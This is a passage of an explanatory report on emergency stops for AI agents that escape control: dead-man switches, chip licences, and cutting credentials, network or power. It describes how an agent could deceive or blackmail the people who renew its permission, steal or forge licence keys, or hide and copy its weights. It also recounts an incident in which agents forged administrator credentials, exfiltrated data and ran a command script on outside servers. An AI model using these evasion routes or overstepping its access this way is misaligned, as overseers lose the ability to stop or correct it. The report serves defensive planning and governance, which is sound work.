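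A fresh challenge proves that the signature is recent, but not that the signer had good reasons to give it, because an agent can pass the challenge on to an honest person and return that person's signature. The random number generator also has to be beyond the agent's control, or the agent could make it repeat an old number.

**The AI deceives the person who renews.** The key is safe and the signature is genuine, but the person signed because the logs looked normal or the agent gave a convincing explanation. Conitzer notes that even a strongly confined AI might use an ordinary text channel to persuade someone to change its environment. Persuading someone to renew a permission is probably easier, since they have done it many times and renewing keeps a useful system running.

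**The AI coerces that person.** The renewer may know that control is lost and sign anyway, perhaps because the AI is blackmailing them, as in Anthropic's simulated company. An agent could also build its own dead-man switch, such as a program on another server that publishes stolen data unless the agent keeps signaling it. Stopping the agent would then cause the damage, much as silence from the leadership could help set off nuclear retaliation under the Soviet Perimeter system. Operators could give renewers a duress code that looks like a normal approval but secretly starts a shutdown. The code protects the renewer from immediate retaliation, but not from a threat that the shutdown itself would carry out.

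### Several key holders

Requiring several people to sign makes all four problems harder for an agent to exploit. Petrie recommends a quorum, in which a minimum number of independent parties must cooperate to issue a licence, mainly as protection against stolen keys.

The key holders who renew a permission need separate sources of information, and preferably different employers, so that one threat or commercial interest doesn't sway them all. Suppose any three of five key holders can renew the permission, and an agent has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each of them. If their judgements are independent, the chance that it deceives at least three is about 0.9 per cent. If all five look at the same falsified dashboard, that chance is still close to 10 per cent.

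A quorum can also fail to renew in time. If each person is available 95 per cent of the time, fewer than three will be available for about 0.12 per cent of renewals. That means less than one false stop a year with 12-hour permissions, but about 61 a year with 10-minute permissions. No group of people will also examine a system carefully every 10 minutes, day and night. They will either approve out of habit or have a program do it for them.

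### Renewal that depends on evidence

A program can handle frequent renewals that would tire a person, but it should renew a short-lived permission only when independent evidence shows that the system is behaving normally. For the small firm, the program could run on the cloud provider's equipment and check the server's network traffic and power use. If the readings are abnormal or missing, it does not renew the permission. An agent that disables the monitoring therefore ends its own permission, whereas disabling an ordinary alarm could let it keep running.

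A dead-man switch doesn't make detection any faster. In the earlier example, the provider took 32 minutes on average to recognise the agent's unusual connections, and 43 minutes in all to stop it. If the program stops renewing a 10-minute permission as soon as it recognises those connections, the permission lasts another 5 minutes on average. The agent then stops after an average of 37 minutes, which is still plenty of time to copy its weights.

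Conditional renewal can also miss a gradual change. Perez warns that an agent may cause harm through a series of small, seemingly sensible steps. A program that examines only the latest 10 minutes could approve every step, so it also needs to compare the agent's latest behaviour with its behaviour over previous days or weeks.

People and programs can share the work. A program could issue the 10-minute permissions, but its authority to do so would expire every 12 hours unless three of five people renewed it. Before signing, each person would have to answer a randomly chosen question about a reading from equipment the agent can't reach, much as the East German driver had to respond to a light. The answers would show that the signers had looked at the readings, though they could still misinterpret them. An agent that fooled the program would have at most 12 hours before people examined the evidence.

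## Can the chips themselves enforce a stop?

Engineers could build a dead-man switch into AI chips. Each chip would need a valid licence, a signed permission for a limited amount of work, and would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. An agent might take over the server around the chip, or copy itself to a data centre that nobody is watching, but it would still need chips with valid licences.

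Some commercial chips already work a little like this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. A licence meant to stop an AI system would have to withstand far more determined attacks.

### Licences in firmware

The quickest approach is to change only the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that in the best case a minimal version could reach new and already sold chips within a year. A regulator would issue each licence as a small file that names one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator would sign the file with a private key, and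 the firmware would contain the matching public key.

The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the chip maker signed the firmware, so that nobody can load a version without the licensing rules.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
3. If it finds none, it reports this and refuses to compute.
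4. If it finds one, it records the serial number, which prevents reuse, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts nearly six days.

Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has the security features that licensing needs. But an owner could try to avoid this by loading older firmware that the chip maker signed before licensing began. A counter that can only go up lets the chip reject old versions. If a later release has a flaw, though, chips that aren't updated past that release stay vulnerable indefinitely.

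Owners could also stockpile licences and keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing them. An agent that found the stockpile could do the same. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that each chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Someone with physical access might still tamper with the meter, so Petrie treats firmware as a stopgap until better-protected chips are available.

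### Thousands of locks on one chip

The better-protected design, which Petrie published in 2025, puts the check into thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block has its own allowance of operations, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block raises the allowance only after receiving a licence signed for its own latest nonce, a random number that prevents old licences from being reused. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block disables the part of the chip it controls.

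That part must be essential to the chip. It could be a circuit for addition, or a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If the switch stops working, data goes to the wrong place and the calculation comes out wrong.

The blocks need little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 tight, because protection against voltage tampering and against attackers who measure a circuit's power use also takes up space. But even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5 per cent of the transistors. Design work may be the bigger obstacle, since engineers have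 to fit the blocks into the chip's data paths, and a faulty block could disable a chip with a valid licence.

An attacker has to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and a single mistake can spoil the calculation. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to close every hole and the attacker needs only one. Suppose a skilled technician can bypass one block without damage 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance of bypassing 10,000 in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A smuggler who wants to unlock thousands of chips would have to do this on each one.

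The calculation assumes that an attacker has to defeat each block separately. If all the blocks share a design flaw or accept signatures from the same key, an attacker who discovers the flaw or the key can open them all. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different kinds of block in each chip. Ansari also describes an alternative design, in which a single guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but breaking into it once is enough to defeat the protection.

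### The main threats

Petrie lists the main ways to defeat the blocks or the system that licenses them, with a defence for each.

| Threat | Result | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reused licence | One licence gives unlimited computing | A new random number for every licence |
| Work routed around the blocks | The chip computes without permission | A layout in which several blocks guard every path |
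| Voltage or laser glitches | A block skips its signature check | Checks at random times and detectors that reset the allowance |
| Edited circuits | A block stays open permanently | Thousands of blocks, placed right beside essential logic |
| Backdoor added in manufacturing | The attacker can open or misuse the blocks | Design audits and dissection of sample chips |
| Stolen issuing key | The thief can sign any number of licences | Several independent signers and different keys for different batches |
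| Deleted issuing keys | Chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places |
| Lost network | Chips stop when their licences run out | Licences that last for days, satellite links or delivery by hand |

Petrie mainly considers a secret organisation with a billion dollars and hardware experts that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. A runaway agent, by contrast, can't cut into a chip unless it gets people to do so, but it may be very good at finding software flaws and stealing passwords. The blocks are therefore strongest against the attacks an agent is least able to carry out, and it would probably go after the issuing keys instead.

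A stolen key would be hard to cancel. Petrie builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can change it, but this also means the issuer can't make existing chips reject the matching private key. Deleting every copy of the private key would eventually stop the agent, but it would also stop everything else running on those chips, and nobody could restart the chips. Anyone able to delete every copy could threaten to do so.

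### Would the licence run out in time?

Petrie gives loss of control as one reason to want an off-switch. In the paper's example, a leading AI company discovers that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems that can develop biological weapons. Governments could then let licences lapse while they decided what to do, and a delay of a few days might be acceptable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also presents chip licences as a way to halt dangerous training runs before they produce an uncontrollable system.

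An agent that is already attacking other computers leaves much less time. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. If the company's chips had needed daily licences that expired at different times of day, and the issuer had refused all renewals from the moment of the alert, only about one chip in nine would have stopped before the agents read the secrets.

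Daily licences would have been fast enough earlier that month, when three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first theft of Hugging Face data. But an issuer would have had to refuse renewals by 10 July, when OpenAI still believed it had fixed the problem.

The allowance is also measured in operations rather than hours. A chip running at a tenth of its capacity would take ten days to use up an allowance meant for one, so an agent could keep running longer on its final licence by working slowly.

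Much shorter licences would create a heavy load for the issuer, because every block needs its own signature. With a million chips and 10,000 blocks on each, renewing twice a day takes about 230,000 signatures a second, and renewing every ten minutes takes almost 17 million. One signature could cover many blocks at once, but the blocks would need extra circuitry to check it.

Combining licences with a power switch would work better in a fast emergency. Every allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, so briefly cutting the power cancels whatever remains of a licence. An agent that got the power restored would still be unable to use the chips until the issuer signed new licences. With the firmware design, an unused licence in the chip's memory would let the agent start again.

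Locking the AI chip doesn't lock the rest of the server. If the small firm's agent has already started a program that copies its weights, the program can keep running on the server's ordinary processor after the model has stopped. The copied weights will need AI chips at their destination, but chips with valid licences can run them, because a licence covers a chip regardless of what it computes. To stop the copy, the issuer would have to find out which chips were running it or stop renewing licences for everyone. Petrie suggests that later designs could license only particular models or approved workloads.

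Some proposals would slow unlicensed chips instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip without a licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This would make a smuggled chip almost worthless, but 10,000 slowed chips could together do as much work as 100 normal ones, which may be enough to run many copies of an agent.

None of the chips in use today have security blocks. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If development started at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without such mechanisms. An escaped model could run on any of these chips it reached.

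### The issuer still has to notice

Like a heartbeat, a valid licence doesn't prove that people still control the system, so someone has to decide when to refuse one. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open how the issuer should decide whom to license. The 2024 paper recommends a regulator rather than the chip maker for this role, because a company might hesitate to refuse licences for fear of bad publicity.

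An issuer that checked only a customer's bills and export status would renew the licences for a runaway agent's chips. Someone therefore still has to detect the agent, and under chip licensing that falls to the issuer, which is further from the system than the developer is. This distance can help, because an agent that has taken over its developer's network may have no access to the issuer's. But the issuer also knows less about what the agent is supposed to be doing, and may depend on the developer's reports.

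### What if someone can forge the signature?

Except in a few of Petrie's backup designs, every licence described so far depends on nobody being able to sign without the private key. That assumption became less certain on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

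Outside experts have looked for clues in a 2 December advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which tells operators to check their systems for certain algorithms, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic curves are mathematical structures used in many signature schemes. Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the smaller 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so it might have issued the same list without any new attack. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also concludes that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough, but says the actual risk is unknown.

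Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right and a chip used one of the 256-bit curves, an attacker with the new method might be able to work out the issuer's private key from the public one. The attacker could then sign licences for every block that accepts that key, so having 10,000 blocks would no longer help.

The issuer couldn't fix this with an update, because both the key and the circuit that checks signatures are part of the silicon. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the episode has made the ability to change algorithms the real measure of readiness. The firmware design is better here, because the chip maker can replace the regulator's key and the program that checks signatures. But the chip will accept an update only after checking the maker's signature, so that signature also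 has to be secure.

Because an algorithm might fail, Petrie recommends that some blocks use quantum-resistant signatures and others no cryptography. Quantum-resistant blocks would need more space. The shortest signatures under ML-DSA, one of the new standards, are 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. Storing one in ordinary on-chip memory, at six transistors per bit, takes about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times the number Petrie allows for a whole block. Even so, 10,000 blocks of 160,000 transistors each would use only 2 per cent of an H100's transistors.

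The blocks without cryptography contain 10,000 secret bits, and only the issuer has a copy. Each licence must include 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. Petrie expects about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded them all would then need roughly 2²⁵ guesses to fake a licence, which takes about a year at one guess a second. To make the secret last five years, Petrie issues licences for these blocks only once a month. Daily licences could reveal the same number of bits in 100 days. These blocks are a sensible backup against theft, but monthly licensing makes them much too slow to stop an agent.

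The companies found the weaknesses while testing what their models could do in cryptography. A system with that ability might forge its own licences without stealing a key. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop such attacks. But those safeguards may no longer work once control is lost. Chips also stay in use for years, so their designers need signatures that will withstand models more capable than today's.

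### Proposals and laws at the end of 2026

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. According to Axios, the center acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attackers. It also wanted countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate so that all such chips would have the mechanism.

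Two years later, the hardware is still at the research stage. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He gives off-switches built into chips the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. By contrast, cloud providers can already suspend a customer's access.

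American lawmakers have concentrated on tracking chips. In 2025, Reuters reported that Congressman Bill Foster was planning a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, addresses tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would verify chips' locations through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft does not mandate kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

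The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Congress was still considering location trackers on 3 December. Even if the bill passes, a tracker will show only where a chip is, and the chips in the July incident were where they were supposed to be.

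The chip industry questions whether even tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes of software location checks already run on H100 chips.

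In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia argued that building kill switches into chips would give hackers and hostile states a target and undermine trust in American technology.

### The case against chip licences

The concern about hackers applies to licences too, even though nobody sends the chips a stop signal. An attacker who shut down the issuer's servers for long enough would stop every chip that depended on them. Longer licences would reduce this risk, but would also give a runaway agent more time. Backup issuers in different places would reduce the risk without giving the agent more time. However, each would need access to signing keys, which would give attackers another place to steal them.

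Governments could also abuse the system. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much information about chips, and too much power to restrict them, could lead to surveillance and hinder legitimate businesses. A country could refuse licences to a rival during a trade dispute, or to researchers it disliked. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a few producers this power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI agreements, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of its member states but can't switch those facilities off remotely.

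One reply is to require several governments to approve each licence. Ansari mentions proposals for approval by all of a group or by a majority. If all of five governments must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. This helps if one government notices a loss of control before the others, but it also makes abuse easier. Requiring only three signatures protects better against abuse, but at least three governments must then be convinced that something is wrong, and refuse to sign, before the chips stop. Nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail.

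Supporters also argue that licences could help exports. If a government is confident that a chip will stop working if smuggled abroad, it may allow sales that it would otherwise ban. Petrie (2024) and O'Gara and colleagues both see this as an incentive for manufacturers. The incentive depends on foreign buyers accepting chips whose licences another country can let expire. Buyers currently have few alternatives, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the manufacture of the most advanced chips. But China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari warns that the three companies' dominance may not last. If buyers turned to manufacturers outside the licensing system, an escaped model would have more places to run without a licence.

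## Can computing, network or power be cut from outside in time?

Until chips with built-in licences are common, stopping a system that ignores its operators means cutting off something else it needs, such as passwords, network access or electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges these measures in six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

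The white paper lists who would act at each step and what could go wrong. The speeds in the table come from OpenAI's July incident where the incident is comparable.

| Step | Who acts | How fast | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | 11 days in July 2026 | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Within a day on 5 July | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
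| Shut down the model | Developer | 10 days in July, including the last copy | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | Minutes if the operator agrees, longer if a court must order it | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has lost control of its own systems |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, data-centre operator | Unknown, because the legal powers are untested | One missed connection is enough |
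| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | No swift lawful route in the United States | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Revoking credentials is quick, but it only works if the agent can't make new ones. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that Artifactory, the company's package store, used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material, along with code for forging credentials, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used it to become administrators again. OpenAI explains that agents that can generate new credentials don't need to leave a hidden program behind to get back in. Cancelling the old credentials would not have kept them out unless the company also replaced the signing key.

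Forcing a network disconnection is difficult because large data centres usually have several internet connections from different carriers, so that one broken cable doesn't take them offline. Suppose a site has six connections, each from a different carrier, and each carrier has a 90 per cent chance of cutting its own within an hour. If these chances are independent, the probability that all six are cut in time is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. The building's operator could unplug all six cables itself, so the carriers would have to be compelled only if the operator were unwilling.

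Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why responders might reach the last step: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the agent may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures are not independent, because a capable agent could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

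### An agent in a rented data centre

The white paper deliberately uses a moderate worked example, a fairly capable agent running on hardware people can identify, because officials might quickly set aside legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

In the example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers rent space and power. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut it down.

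Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. It extorts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than its victims can respond. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

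That leaves the data-centre operator, who sees a customer with a valid contract and paid bills. A hospital that traced the attack to the building would have to persuade the operator to disconnect this customer. The firm, trusting its logs, would insist that nothing had happened. If the operator refused, the authorities would need a court order. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), getting one could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

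Switching off the servers would stop the agent if they held its only copy. It would not cancel the credentials the agent had created in hospitals and utilities, which a surviving copy or a criminal who found them could still use. The example is also easier than many real cases because the agent runs in one place. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so they cannot be shut down at a single point.

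### Backup power and emergency buttons

Data centres are built to survive power cuts. When the grid supply fails, batteries take over at once and generators, usually diesel, start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The same backup equipment would start if a utility disconnected a site to stop an AI.

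Suppose officials need a day to get an order and the generators have fuel for two more days. An agent with a one-gigabit connection could send 32,400 gigabytes in those three days, enough for about 230 copies of the 140-gigabyte model in the earlier example. Officials could block fuel deliveries, but that only helps once the tanks are nearly empty.

Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in the electricity use of AI data centres are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems or causing them to malfunction. Because backup equipment can fail in this way, a grid cut might stop some sites sooner than their operators expect, but nobody planning an emergency stop could know which ones.

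A willing operator can open the breakers inside the building, which also cuts off the batteries and generators, so the utility isn't needed. If the operator is unwilling, the generators will probably keep running. Disconnecting the grid is most useful in the few cases where nobody can get the operator to act and the backup supply is absent, broken or out of fuel. This supports the white paper's view that disconnection is at best a weak backstop.

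Many computer rooms have a faster control, an emergency power-off button, often near the exit. It is mainly for fires and electrical accidents, when rescuers need to know the equipment is no longer live. Unlike a grid cut, it normally disconnects the room from its batteries and generators too. If the wiring doesn't depend on software, an agent can't block the button over the network.

People have pressed emergency power-off buttons by accident, for example by mistaking one for a door release. A sudden loss of power can damage equipment and destroy unsaved work, and restarting a large site can take hours. Operators therefore try to prevent people from using the buttons by fitting covers, locks, alarms or delays, and some leave the buttons out where building rules allow.

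A cover over the shutdown button adds only a few seconds in an emergency, but a missing button, or a key that only an absent manager has, could be a much more serious obstacle. Each button also usually serves a single room, so stopping an agent spread across a large site may require people in several rooms or buildings to act at about the same time.

### OpenAI's stop, 19 to 29 July 2026

A developer that controls the hardware can still need days to stop a model. In the first hours of 20 July, after OpenAI had begun stopping the ExploitGym tests, responders shut down six groups of software containers and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which the agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for their message board.

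Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It moved its research containers into stronger sandboxes and at first denied them any outgoing network access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from this environment.

By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. But on 29 July, it shut down one more model checkpoint (a version saved during training) that belonged to the same family and had received little traffic.

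The 23 July report was therefore premature. About four days after it began the shutdown, OpenAI believed the whole model family was off, but it took about ten days in total to switch off the last version it found. Its account of this period describes no attempt by the models to prevent the shutdown.

OpenAI could have taken less than ten days. It had already stopped the dangerous tests, and it was preserving evidence and helping other companies investigate. But the last checkpoint shows that finding every running copy can take longer than switching one off. A checkpoint that does little work is easy to overlook, and a model trying to avoid shutdown would have reason to keep its activity low.

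A developer could prepare for this by keeping a current list of every checkpoint, derived model and running job on a system its agents can't edit. Without this list, staff have to search for copies during the emergency, when they may doubt their records.

Switching off the models didn't make the affected computers trustworthy. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the servers it knew the agents had compromised, and started to rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage. It moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them.

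### Copies on other people's machines

A developer's own shutdown can't stop a copy that runs on someone else's hardware. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. They exclude these agents from their analysis because cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

The July incident is evidence about several of the skills involved. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They used Artifactory as a relay to move a 731-megabyte file. They also encrypted a smaller archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. An agent might smuggle out a much larger file in the same way.

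However, the agents installed a small control script on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds, it checked a public dataset for new commands and carried them out. The models that wrote those commands still ran in OpenAI's computing environment. Shutting down those models would have stopped new commands from reaching the script, unless other agents or people who had found the dataset sent their own.

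To copy itself, a model would also have had to obtain its own weights, move them out and find enough AI chips to run them. The incident shows that agents could do much of the hacking this requires, but not that they tried to copy themselves or could have completed every step.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, which makes it easier to find enough chips. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes. Training also has to process trillions of tokens within a few months, whereas a running agent can work through a few at a time.

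For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, training takes

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 chip that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 500 years for this training, so a developer would need 6,000 such chips to finish in a month. But the finished weights take up only 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two reduces the file to 35 gigabytes, which fits on one chip, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

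The largest models need more chips than this, but the gap between training and running them is similarly wide. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Watching the few largest data centres might reveal a new training run but could easily miss an escaped copy.

Anyone who wants to switch off a copy of an AI first has to find the machine it is running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing the AI through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. In a favourable case, this would lead to a few data centres, which the authorities could shut down fairly easily.

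An agent can hide its address by sending traffic through other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July with the customer's container at Modal. An investigator tracing this traffic would have reached the container first, and then needed its owner's records to go further.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest looking for text the AI has written. Detection software can search for typical features of machine writing, and some developers add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. But software outside the model often adds this pattern when it picks each word, so a copy that controls that software could leave the watermark out. Even a successful match might identify only an account on a website, not the machine that produced the text.

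Defenders could also slow the spread before they have found every copy. Cloud providers, banks and freelancing sites could check that each new customer is a real person, which would make it harder for an agent to earn money and rent chips. Security teams could look for weaknesses in advance, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with rogue AIs. The customer checks would not stop an agent that used stolen accounts or had human accomplices.

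Barnett and colleagues warn that locating rogue AIs could be "effectively impossible" if many copies run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hacked machines. They consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down such a system. Cutting computing, network or power from outside is therefore most likely to work during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period after a capable system has become independent but before it has set up backup copies. In this period, the system still depends on computers that people can identify.

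### Three measures with global reach

Once copies of an AI have spread around the world, cutting the power to individual sites is no longer enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND assesses three measures the United States could try at short notice and on its own: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that would attack the rogue system. He assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, so that even very harmful measures deserve consideration.

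A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. This would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small electronic components.

A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field from an electromagnetic pulse to about a tenth of its strength outside, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. The design of large data centres may shield their chips well, but long power lines pick up much more of the pulse. The attack might therefore damage the grid more than the computers it targeted. The data centre's generators could then keep an AI running while people nearby had no electricity.

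The area of strong effect is also fairly small. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces more than 75 per cent of the peak field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take about 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between detonations, though nobody knows how much.

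Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the pulse could harm the people fighting it more than the AI itself. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If officials know where the AI is running, cutting power to a group of data centres or even a whole region would do less damage.

An **internet shutdown** would aim to stop copies of the AI from spreading further or coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

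Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share routes to internet addresses. If the largest backbone companies withdrew all their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and their monitoring systems might automatically reverse the withdrawal. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

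The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States, so Vermeer thinks the system is perhaps the easier target. But other servers keep temporary copies of the information, so most lookups wouldn't fail until about a day after the root servers were cut off. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses it needed wouldn't have to look them up.

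The most direct way to cut the network is to physically disconnect cables. Disconnecting it completely is infeasible because there are more than 600 active or planned submarine cables and over 1,000 exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the AI's copies could still communicate more slowly through satellites and private links.

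Any of these shutdowns would disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and industry, and would take away the network people would need to organise their response. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet.

**AI against AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of software that could fight a rogue AI on the computers it had taken over. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto those computers and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

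Both the vermin and the hunter would need strong hacking skills, and the vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. People would have to keep control of the hunter, but the restrictions needed for that might make it too weak to win. The hunter would have one important advantage, which is that its operators could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal.

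Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. He also concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, and that countries should coordinate their plans before one happens. His study doesn't cover local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so it gives no reason to neglect them while an AI is still in a few known places.

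### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher argues that the right way to cut off an AI depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, many systems might interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs can in a stock-market crash. In an adversarial case, an AI is working against human control.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. Interrupting the interaction can be enough to stop the problem, and people can investigate before restarting. The breakers should be fail-safe, even when someone has compromised them.

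An adversary could adapt to a predictable breaker or wait until someone resets it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalation against adversaries, in which people authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He divides both breakers and escalation into three classes.

| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
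|---|---|---|
| 0: up to a single facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of selected systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
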